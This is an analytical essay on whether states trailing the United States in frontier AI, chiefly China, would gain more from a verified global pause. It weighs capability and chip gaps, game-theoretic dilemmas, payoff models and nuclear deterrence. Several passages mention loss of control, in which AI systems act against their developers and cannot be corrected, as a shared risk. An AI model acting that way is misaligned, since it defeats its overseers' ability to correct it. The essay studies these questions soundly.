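# Why trailing states might favour a global pause of frontier AI development

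## Who leads, who trails and what a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. American companies lead that work, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Campaigners and some researchers want governments to agree on a pause, meaning a mutual, verified halt to developing more capable systems. Opponents usually answer that China would use the time to overtake the United States. A less familiar argument is that a trailing state may gain more from a worldwide halt than the leader does, because the halt denies the leader a victory that the trailing state could not have won for itself.

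Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, is a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps mistaking this for a proposal that America stop alone. The supporter of a pause says of the Chinese that "they're losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours." The opponent ignores this point, and Alexander does not develop it. The supporter also grants that China might refuse, and Beijing publicly rejected calls to slow down in September 2026.

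Losing a race gives a state reason to want it cancelled only if second place is worth much less than first. The maker of the second-best phone, for example, doesn't want phone development to stop. Alexander's inference therefore depends on the prize being unusual. The prize most often proposed is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically and militarily relevant work. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every other state. Second place would then be worth very little, and a state that expected to finish second would have good reason to want the race stopped.

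Advocates of a pause also fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing list this among the risks that no country can handle alone. A shared danger gives both sides a reason to stop, but it does not explain why the trailing side should have a stronger one. The claim that trailing states have more reason to favour a pause therefore rests mainly on the fear of a rival's victory.

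### A leader, a near rival and the middle powers

The leader is the country with the most capable AI programme, currently the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Any country behind the leader is a trailing state, but trailing states differ greatly in what they would give up by pausing.

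China is a near rival with some chance of overtaking the United States. Middle powers have diplomatic or industrial weight but almost no chance of building superintelligence first. France has a serious AI company in Mistral, but its 2025 model Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch's index, compared with 139 for China's DeepSeek-R1, released that January, and 147 for OpenAI's o3. Hardware is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

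A pause would require China to give up a small chance at a very large prize, whereas middle powers have no realistic chance of winning to give up. Middle powers also worry about depending on foreign models, a more immediate concern than superintelligence. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said Europeans at the Munich Security Conference feared that Washington might one day cut their companies off from American models and were also uneasy about relying on Chinese ones.

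Whether China is "losing" depends partly on its goals. On the same podcast, Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially any cognitive task a human can, while Beijing mostly wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Edelman agreed that "race" is too simple a word, though he thought the idea more deeply rooted in China than in the United States. Their view could support or weaken Alexander's argument. A government that is not pursuing superintelligence gives up little by forgoing it, but it may also doubt that anyone else will soon build it, and so have no reason to fear losing.

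### The gap in months and the gap in chips

China is close behind the United States in model capability. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Late in 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 on Epoch's capabilities index, a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April.

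The lag has probably shortened since then. The evidence is indirect, because the newer measures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, and the open-weight and Chinese groups overlap heavily but not entirely. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated in July that the lag on hacking tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's October model had roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks.

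A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leader is moving fast. In July 2026, British and American government testers published their findings on Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that its October successor had reached the level of one American model within 93 days, but still trailed the strongest closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

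These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. The AI Security Institute notes that the June model was not Anthropic's most capable, and a company that keeps its best system in-house is further ahead than outside tests show. Edelman put the American lead at three months, six months or 18, depending on whom one asks. For released models in late 2026, the best estimate seems to be about four to seven months.

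The gap in computing capacity is far wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Sales records suggested that the buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Horinger is still growing, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Cottier and Bye expect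 it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

Comparing the biggest site in each country exaggerates the national gap, since the shares of 72% and 10% give a ratio of about seven to one. Smuggling also makes the count less certain. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The gap is widest in production. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory chips that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of scarce high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

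### Why a large gap in chips makes a small gap in months

Part of the explanation is that one measure is a ratio and the other is a delay, and when growth is fast, a large ratio can mean a short delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's effective computing power (chips and better methods together) grows tenfold each year. A rival with a tenth as much is then twelve months behind. If the rival can copy methods that triple what its chips achieve, the leader's advantage falls to a factor of 3.3 and the delay to about six months.

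The leader's methods do spread to trailing states through publication, imitation, hiring or theft, a process called diffusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. The most useful shortcut is distillation, used loosely here to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can make a laboratory's computing power go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it.

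The important point for the claim that China is losing is that imitation and distillation can bring a laboratory closer to the leader but not past it. To pass the leader, a laboratory has to invent something better, and Epoch sees no reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to invent faster. If anything, it expects them to invent more slowly, because most of a laboratory's computing budget goes on experiments. China can therefore stay seven months behind for years without getting any closer to winning. The delay could also lengthen if American companies stop selling access to their best models, or if they run more copies of those models to speed up their own research.

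Observers disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, has said that it may be widening, whereas China is closing it according to the headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Epoch forecasts that the gap will probably not narrow much over two or three years, but is much less certain about the period after that, as Chinese chip production develops. That supports the first half of Alexander's sentence fairly well, at least over the period in which negotiators would have to work.

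### What stops, and what keeps running

Alexander wrote his dialogue because people often confuse a pause with a unilateral pause, in which only one country stops. Almost nobody proposes the unilateral kind. Astral Codex Ten quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China must also sign, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to commit that no country falls behind by stopping. A trailing state would gain a chance to overtake the leader if only the leader stopped, but would lose whatever chance it had if it stopped alone.

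A slowdown is weaker than a pause because development continues, at lower speed or under closer supervision. If both countries go at half speed, the leader still arrives first, so a slowdown gives a worried trailing state little more than extra time. A permanent ban goes further than a pause because it has no conditions under which it would be lifted. It would prevent the leader from winning, but also the near rival. Development may resume after a pause, so a trailing state has to consider where it would stand then, which depends on how the pause changes the gap between it and the leader.

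Alexander's supporter somewhat blurs these distinctions. The plan has a red line that would trigger the pause and green lines, or agreed methods of controlling AI, that would end it. But the supporter also describes the pause as monitored improvement more than a total stop, which is closer to a slowdown. China would then have less incentive to accept than it does in the dialogue.

A pause would stop the training of more capable models. Both countries could still run existing models, which is called inference, so people would keep the chatbots and coding tools they use now. That suits China rather well if Chan is right that Beijing cares most about putting AI to use across the economy. But the Huawei servers at Horinger are built for both training and inference, so a treaty that allowed inference and banned training would need inspectors who could tell which of the two a data centre was doing.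 Alexander's supporter suggests that each country monitor the other's data centres, and thinks this would be less intrusive than nuclear inspections. The worry is breakout, in which a party to the pause secretly resumes development.

### Three dilemmas

Suppose two states can each stop or continue frontier AI development. This gives four possible outcomes, and how each state ranks them determines whether an agreement can hold.

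| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only the other side stops | Both stop | Neither stops | Only one's own side stops |
| Trust dilemma | Both stop | Only the other side stops | Neither stops | Only one's own side stops |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer a mutual halt. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking its own. An agreement can hold only with inspection and penalties that change the rewards.

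In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers a mutual halt but fears being the only one to stop. A mutual halt is stable if both sides expect it, and so is a race. The worse it would be to stop alone, the more confident a state must be that the other side will stop too. If a state values a mutual halt at 4, continuing while the other side stops at 3, a race at 1 and stopping alone at 0, stopping is worthwhile when the other side is at least 50% likely to stop. If stopping alone is instead valued at minus 10, because the other side might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the required likelihood rises to about 92%.

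The two states may rank the outcomes differently. For a trailing state that expects to lose, "neither stops" means defeat, so it strongly prefers a mutual halt. A leader that is confident of winning, and of controlling what it builds, may prefer the race to a mutual halt, in which case it faces no dilemma and will refuse to halt.

The security dilemma describes how states come to fear each other. One state builds up its capabilities to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack. In the table's terms, both may hold the trust ordering, in which a mutual halt comes first, while each suspects the other of holding the prisoner's ordering, in which the best outcome is to continue while the rival stops. AI makes such suspicions hard to dispel. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua scholars, warns that governments may mistake an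 AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack. Construction is ambiguous too. Anyone with satellite photographs can count the cooling towers at Horinger, but the photographs don't show whether Beijing means to overtake the United States or only to avoid depending on it.

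## What a trailing state loses if its rival finishes first

The case for expecting latecomers to do badly out of frontier AI rests on the idea that AI will speed up its own development, until a lead of a few months becomes one that nobody can close. Countries that come late to other technologies often do well out of them. Germany industrialised decades after Britain but was making more steel by 1900.

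### How a lead of months could become permanent

AI systems already write much of the code used in AI research, but people still direct the work. If AI systems took over the rest, from designing experiments to interpreting the results, a laboratory could do more research by running more copies of its best model. Each improvement to the model would make every copy better at finding further improvements. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion.

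Once AI can automate AI research, the country with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest. Its lead in capability could become overwhelming even if its lead in time stayed the same. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 71% of that capability. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, a rival six months behind has less than 2%. The rival might also fall further behind in time, because the number of automated researchers a country can run depends on its chips. America's sevenfold advantage in computing capacity would therefore matter more than it does now.

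A technical lead threatens other countries only if the leader can turn it into power. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways this might happen. Superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Or it might speed up science and manufacturing so much that the leader's wealth alone changes the balance of power.

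Middle powers hope that specialising will keep them from being left behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the European Union, India, Japan and others want a strong position in some part of the AI industry, such as chips or data centres. They also hope that using AI well will bring them as much as inventing it brings the leader. The Council is unsure this can work if the best models keep needing enormous resources and can be used to build their successors.

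Sytsma (2026) modelled the economic route in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The model simulates a leading and a trailing bloc that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. These effects tend to widen the lead, while imitation and investment help the trailing bloc catch up. Since nobody knows how strong each effect will be, Sytsma drew the strengths at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years.

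The gap between the leader and the trailing bloc tended to close in about a fifth of the model's runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the trailing bloc's within 20 years. A longer head start made this 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, which depended on the strength of the feedback. Even a short lead can compound in this model, so being only a few months behind is less reassuring for China than it sounds.

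Sytsma's fractions depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the extreme cases, but the ranges Sytsma chose made one occur in about five of every eight runs. The model also assumes that AI can do any human job and stays under control. Its result on timing is more useful. Sytsma let the trailing bloc respond once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's research and hardware supply. Even the strongest response prevented the 100-fold gap in only about 12% of cases where an intelligence explosion was under way, compared with 93% where the gap had grown through slower accumulation. This suggests that a trailing state may act too late if it waits for proof that it is losing.

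### What the race is worth to each side

A state's preference between a pause and a race depends on how likely it is to win, how bad losing would be and how dangerous the race is. A simple inequality combines these. Let victory be worth 1 and a catastrophe that ruins everyone 0. Let *s* be the value of the present balance of power, which a pause would preserve, and *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If it does not, the state wins with probability *w*, and otherwise it lives under the winner, which is worth *d*. The state prefers a pause when

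*s* > (1 − *c*)[*w* + (1 − *w*)*d*]

The right-hand side is the value of racing. The table gives this value for three kinds of state when *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2. The numbers are only illustrative. For a middle power with no chance of winning, "racing" means letting the others race.

| | Chance of winning (*w*) | Value of racing if *d* = 0 | Value of racing if *d* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.736 |
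| Near rival | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.544 |
| Middle power | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

If living under the winner is worth nothing, racing is worth 0.64 to the leader, more than the 0.5 it would get from a pause, so it prefers to race. Racing is worth only 0.16 to the near rival, which therefore strongly prefers the pause. The leader would prefer the pause only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.375. The near rival would prefer it even if that chance were zero, because racing would still be worth only 0.2. These figures illustrate Alexander's remark about the losing side's stronger incentive.

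If losing is tolerable enough, with *d* above about 0.53, the near rival switches from preferring a pause to preferring a race. At *d* = 0.6, racing is worth 0.544 to it, slightly more than a pause. A middle power switches later, at 0.625, because it has no chance of victory to add to the value of racing. Dissatisfaction with the present balance also makes a pause less attractive. If the near rival values that balance at 0.3 instead of 0.5, perhaps because it resents American limits on its chip supply, it prefers to race once *d* passes about 0.22.

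The inequality compares outcomes and does not show that a state would keep its promise to pause. A near rival that prefers a mutual pause to a race might like it even better to continue in secret while the leader stops.

### Living under the winner

Much therefore depends on *d*, and estimating it means judging the winner's intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the winner uses its advantage to end another country's existence as an independent state. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts two possible results of an American victory as near-total disempowerment for China: the Communist Party loses power, or China ceases to be a great power. These are very different losses. Party leaders, who would decide whether to support a pause, might assign zero value to a future in which the Party has lost power,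 while an ordinary citizen might find life in a weaker but richer China quite bearable.

Some American statements give trailing states grounds for pessimism. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and has spoken of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Amodei runs a company, not a government, but Beijing may not distinguish very sharply between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

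There are also reasons for a higher *d*. Delaney points out that Washington might choose not to bring down the Chinese government even if it could. A confrontation would reduce trade and divert resources from a booming economy, and if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, it would put American cities at risk.

Patell and Guest see two problems with relying on an American promise to behave well. First, penalties that restrain a government today, such as damage to its reputation, may seem trivial once it dominates everyone else, so an aggressive government could make the promise and break it after winning. Second, intentions change, because governments change and because great power may alter the people who hold it. One partial remedy would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. They doubt that any such measure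 could fully reassure a rival certain of both American victory and American hostility, but a rival unsure of either would need much less convincing.

If Washington persuaded Beijing that life after an American victory would be tolerable, it would reduce the danger of war, but it would also remove part of China's reason for wanting a pause. This applies even more strongly to America's allies. A European government that trusts Washington may put *d* at 0.8, which makes letting the race continue worth 0.64 to that government. It may then prefer to stay close to the United States and hope the Americans win. The Europeans at Munich who feared losing access to American models were, in effect, lowering their estimate of *d*.

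American officials, investors and commentators also fear losing the race, though the wider American public may hold these views less firmly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". The paper describes the usual worry as an authoritarian state using its victory to abolish free elections and make its rule permanent.

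In the inequality, fear of a Chinese victory slightly favours a mutual pause, although people usually cite it as a reason to keep racing. Racing is worth 0.736 to the leader if a Chinese victory would be tolerable (*d* = 0.6) but 0.64 if it would be a disaster (*d* = 0), because even a leader has some chance of losing. The same fear is a powerful argument against a unilateral pause. Suppose that stopping alone cut America's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.1. The value of its prospects would fall from 0.736 to 0.512 if a Chinese victory were tolerable, and from 0.64 to 0.08 if it were a disaster. Citing the danger of a Chinese victory against every kind of pause repeats the mistake made by the opponent in Alexander's dialogue.

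### Whether winning would bring domination

All of this assumes that the winner could impose its will on everyone else. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption for the sake of argument, but say it requires AI both to produce a sudden leap in military capability and to overcome nuclear deterrents. If capability rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, and the winner could not safely attack a nuclear-armed country whose deterrent still worked.

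Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a sufficient leap is likely. In their example, a country whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get far ahead, and trailing states could prevent that by learning from the leader's models or stealing them. AI companies generally rate two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the most capable state hackers. A rival facing defeat might also resort to sabotage. Finally, military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly even a very intelligent system could get them built.

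Theft is perhaps the best of these reasons, but Delaney notes that China's shortage of chips could leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. A six-month delay could also mean a gap of one level or a dozen, depending on how fast research accelerates. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely, and a leader that had lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate others. They conclude only that decisive strategic advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. Their argument is a good one against racing, but it offers little comfort to a trailing state, because it turns some of the chance of defeat into a chance of catastrophe, and at *d* = 0 both are worth nothing.

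The political scientist James Fearon makes the case for nuclear deterrence in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape retaliation, the winner would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop them all after launch. A surprise attack would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and hitting them almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse, and the defender could keep adding decoys. Fearon thinks a perfect missile shield would be harder still, and an enemy could get round it by smuggling bombs into the country or releasing them from underwater drones near its ports.

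Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy but is fairly safe from invasion because of its nuclear forces. If he is right, even the 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's simulations would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed state, and would give it only limited power to coerce one. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance leads to military dominance. Fearon accepts that early users of advanced AI might seize marginal territory. Nuclear deterrence also protects some trailing states much better than others. China and Russia have large arsenals, while Japan, Germany and Brazil have none. Japan and Germany rely on American protection, which would be little help against a threat from the United States itself.

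Others think deterrence is more fragile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects such claims, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that the winner's advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Fearon expects threatened states to adapt, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that strategic weapons take a long time to change. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated military science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than a defender could repair them.

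Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, and that viruses were once hard to imagine. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the threat is likely. Fearon's more specific objection, that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, would apply even to a very intelligent attacker.

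Formal models can settle the matter by assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to mount, succeeds with probability π and wins a prize *V*, but brings retaliation worth −*D* if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is one in ten. The threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting safe. The paper's model of the AI race lacks this protection because it assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot strike back. In terms of the inequality, it sets *d* close to zero, an assumption that Fearon disputes for nuclear-armed states.

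A trailing state can decide whether it wants a pause without settling this dispute. Suppose, ignoring catastrophe, that finishing first brings domination with probability *p*. If it does, the near rival has its usual 0.2 chance of winning and otherwise gets nothing. If it doesn't, both countries keep roughly their present standing and gain better technology, which is worth, say, 0.6. Racing is then worth 0.6 − 0.4*p* to the near rival, so it would prefer a pause worth 0.5 once *p* exceeds 25%. On these numbers, China could think domination unlikely and still want the race stopped. A government that considered superintelligence a fantasy would put *p* near zero and keep building.

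Beijing's beliefs about superintelligence may therefore matter more than what is technically possible. Patell and Guest similarly argue that the danger of war could rise even if decisive strategic advantage turned out to be unattainable. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Delaney says influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He expects China's awareness to grow as AI's effects become clearer, and sees about a 70% chance that it will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone.

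## What a pause does to the gap between countries

Most designs for a pause would freeze some sources of the present balance of power and leave others free to change, which makes a pause harder for a trailing state to judge. A country's position in AI depends on its models, its chips and the methods its researchers know, and a treaty might freeze one of these and not the others. The table compares four designs, assuming that every country bound by the halt complies.

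| What stops | Lead in models | Lead in chips | How a near rival might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's training | Shrinks, then may reverse | Free to change | The best offer it could get |
| Both countries' training, while chip-making grows | Stays fixed | Free to change | Attractive if it expects to gain on chips |
| Both countries' training and chip growth | Stays fixed | Stays fixed | Safe, but second place for as long as the treaty lasts |
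| Training runs above a set size, while methods improve | Depends on who finds better methods and how fast they spread | Free to change, but worth less in any single run | Attractive if it can reach the limit too |

Almost nobody proposes that the leading country halt alone, but the case is worth examining because it shows how much time a lead gives a country, and because a mutual pause becomes unilateral as soon as one side cheats.

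### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that if the leading state stopped, a trailing state would need longer than its current lag to catch up, perhaps twice as long. If the United States stopped today with China six months behind, China might need a year. Gan divides a trailing state's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader. The further behind a country is, the more there is for it to copy, so its progress would slow as it caught up.

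In the simplest version of the model, own research moves the trailing state forward by a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, diffusion is contributing δ*G* a month. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment, δ*G*/*a*. The trailing state then catches up in

ln(1 + *u*)/δ months

Suppose the leader advances one step a month and the trailing state keeps pace six steps behind. The trailing state copies 0.8 of each step and works out the other 0.2 itself, so *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 13%. When the leader halts, it stops producing new work to copy. The gap falls to 3.5 steps after three months and 1.9 after six. By then the trailing state is moving at less than half its old speed, and it needs another six months to close the gap, mostly through its own research. A country that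 had kept the same pace without copying would have closed the gap in six months, because the leader's halt would not have slowed it down.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a negotiated pause. The group suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12. Gan set the lead at six months and calculated how much copying would produce a 12-month catch-up. Under the simple formula, copying accounts for 80% of the trailing state's initial progress. The figure is 81% in Gan's full model, in which AI speeds up research and computing power doubles every six months.

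Nobody has measured that share, and Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. Small changes in the inputs change the estimate substantially. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion would be 94% of initial progress with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. It would also be 58% with a six-month lead and a nine-month catch-up time.

Twelve months may be too long an estimate of China's catch-up time. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research. China has about a seventh of America's computing capacity, so its own research should run at about 37% of the American pace. In Gan's calibration, the figure is only 13%, the pace that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Gan also tries cases in which the trailing state does more of its own research, and interpolating between them suggests that China would catch up in roughly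 eight months. Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip than American ones, which would lengthen that time.

A country that catches up during a pause may still lose the race. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for three years while its rival keeps going. The rival overtakes it, but then slows down because it has nothing left to copy. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The United States might therefore pause unilaterally, lose its lead for a couple of years, and still win the race. But that would be of little use if China could do something decisive with better AI in the meantime.

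### When the leader slows down

A leader that slows without stopping still gives its rival work to copy, but it also keeps advancing. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − *a*)/δ, the size at which the two countries progress equally fast. The rival eventually overtakes unless ν is at least *a*, the speed at which the rival could advance without copying anything.

In the example above, that threshold is 0.2 steps a month. If the leader moved at half speed, its lead would shrink from six steps and level off at about 2.2. At a tenth of full speed, it would lose the lead after about 16 months. Even at half speed, once the lead had shrunk, the rival could catch up within about seven months of a complete halt, compared with 12 before.

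In Gan's full model, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least about 0.86% of its computing power on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, the rival overtakes after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the calibrated rival does so little research of its own. If China's research ran at 37% of the American pace, the same formula would put the threshold at about 7%. That would still allow a very large slowdown, but a leader at the threshold would have almost no time left to respond to anything.

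### Chips that keep growing

In a mutual pause neither country's models improve, so the gap in capability stays the same, but chip factories may keep running. When Alexander published his dialogue, one reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that China might accept a verified pause now because it is behind in chips and chip factories, and would then use the time to catch up. Another imagined China starting to cheat years later, when America's lead had fallen from ten years to two. Both readers assume that America's advantage in chips is temporary and that a pause would waste it.

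The inequality that compares racing with pausing shows why a leader might take this seriously. With the same 20% chance of catastrophe and defeat worth nothing, racing is worth 0.64 to a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning. If Chinese chips improved enough during the pause to cut that chance to 0.6, a resumed race would be worth only 0.48 to the leader, and its value to the near rival would double from 0.16 to 0.32. The pause itself is worth 0.5, so the United States, as the leader, would by then want it to continue, though it might have refused to start one.

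Chinese chip production is growing from a very low base. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but probably not to catch Nvidia, because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding. Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip, link many more chips together and improve the software that runs them. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the training version of its Ascend 960 chip will arrive nine months ahead of schedule, though the company admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

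High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy, remains a bottleneck for China. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes it in volume. Huawei ships its own but does not say who makes it. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* does not necessarily show rapid catching up, because a domestic share can rise simply because imports fall.

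Huawei's output is now about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Even if that ratio doubled every year, Huawei would need more than four and a half years to match Nvidia's annual production, and longer to match the stock of chips already in American data centres. The objection therefore seems weak against a pause of a year or two. It is much stronger against Plan A, whose five-year pause would begin in 2035, because today's production figures are of very little help in predicting who will be making the most chips in 2040.

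China also uses many chips that it doesn't own. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, China can use the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips through foreign cloud services in 2026, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply that all the AI chips inside China at the end of 2025 totalled about 2 million H100-equivalents.

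Washington and the American laboratories may stop Chinese developers from using much of the American technology they have relied on. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes moves in November against smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as a result.

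In Gan's model, obstructing diffusion delays the trailing state more than obstructing its access to hardware. Halving the growth of the state's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. Part of that difference arises because the model is calibrated so that most progress comes from diffusion. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

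Computing power matters even if the gap in models never changes. Gan finds that a trailing state with as much computing power as the leader could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of 12. Growth in computing power on both sides also shortens the time needed to catch up. After two years of a mutual pause, a secret programme would need less than six months to reach the leader's frozen level, which makes it harder to respond to cheating in time.

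### Second place by treaty

Freezing chip growth as well would remove the American objection but give China a reason to object. The United States would keep its sevenfold advantage in computing capacity and its better models for as long as the treaty lasted, so countries that expected to gain ground would give up the most.

Whether China should want chips frozen therefore depends on whether it expects the gap to widen or narrow. If the November restrictions work, the gap will widen, and a freeze would protect China from falling further behind. If Huawei's plans work, a freeze would stop China from narrowing it. Washington's interest is the opposite in each case, so two governments with the same forecast would tend to disagree about whether the treaty should cover chips. They could agree quite easily to leave chips out if each believed it would do better in an open competition to make them.

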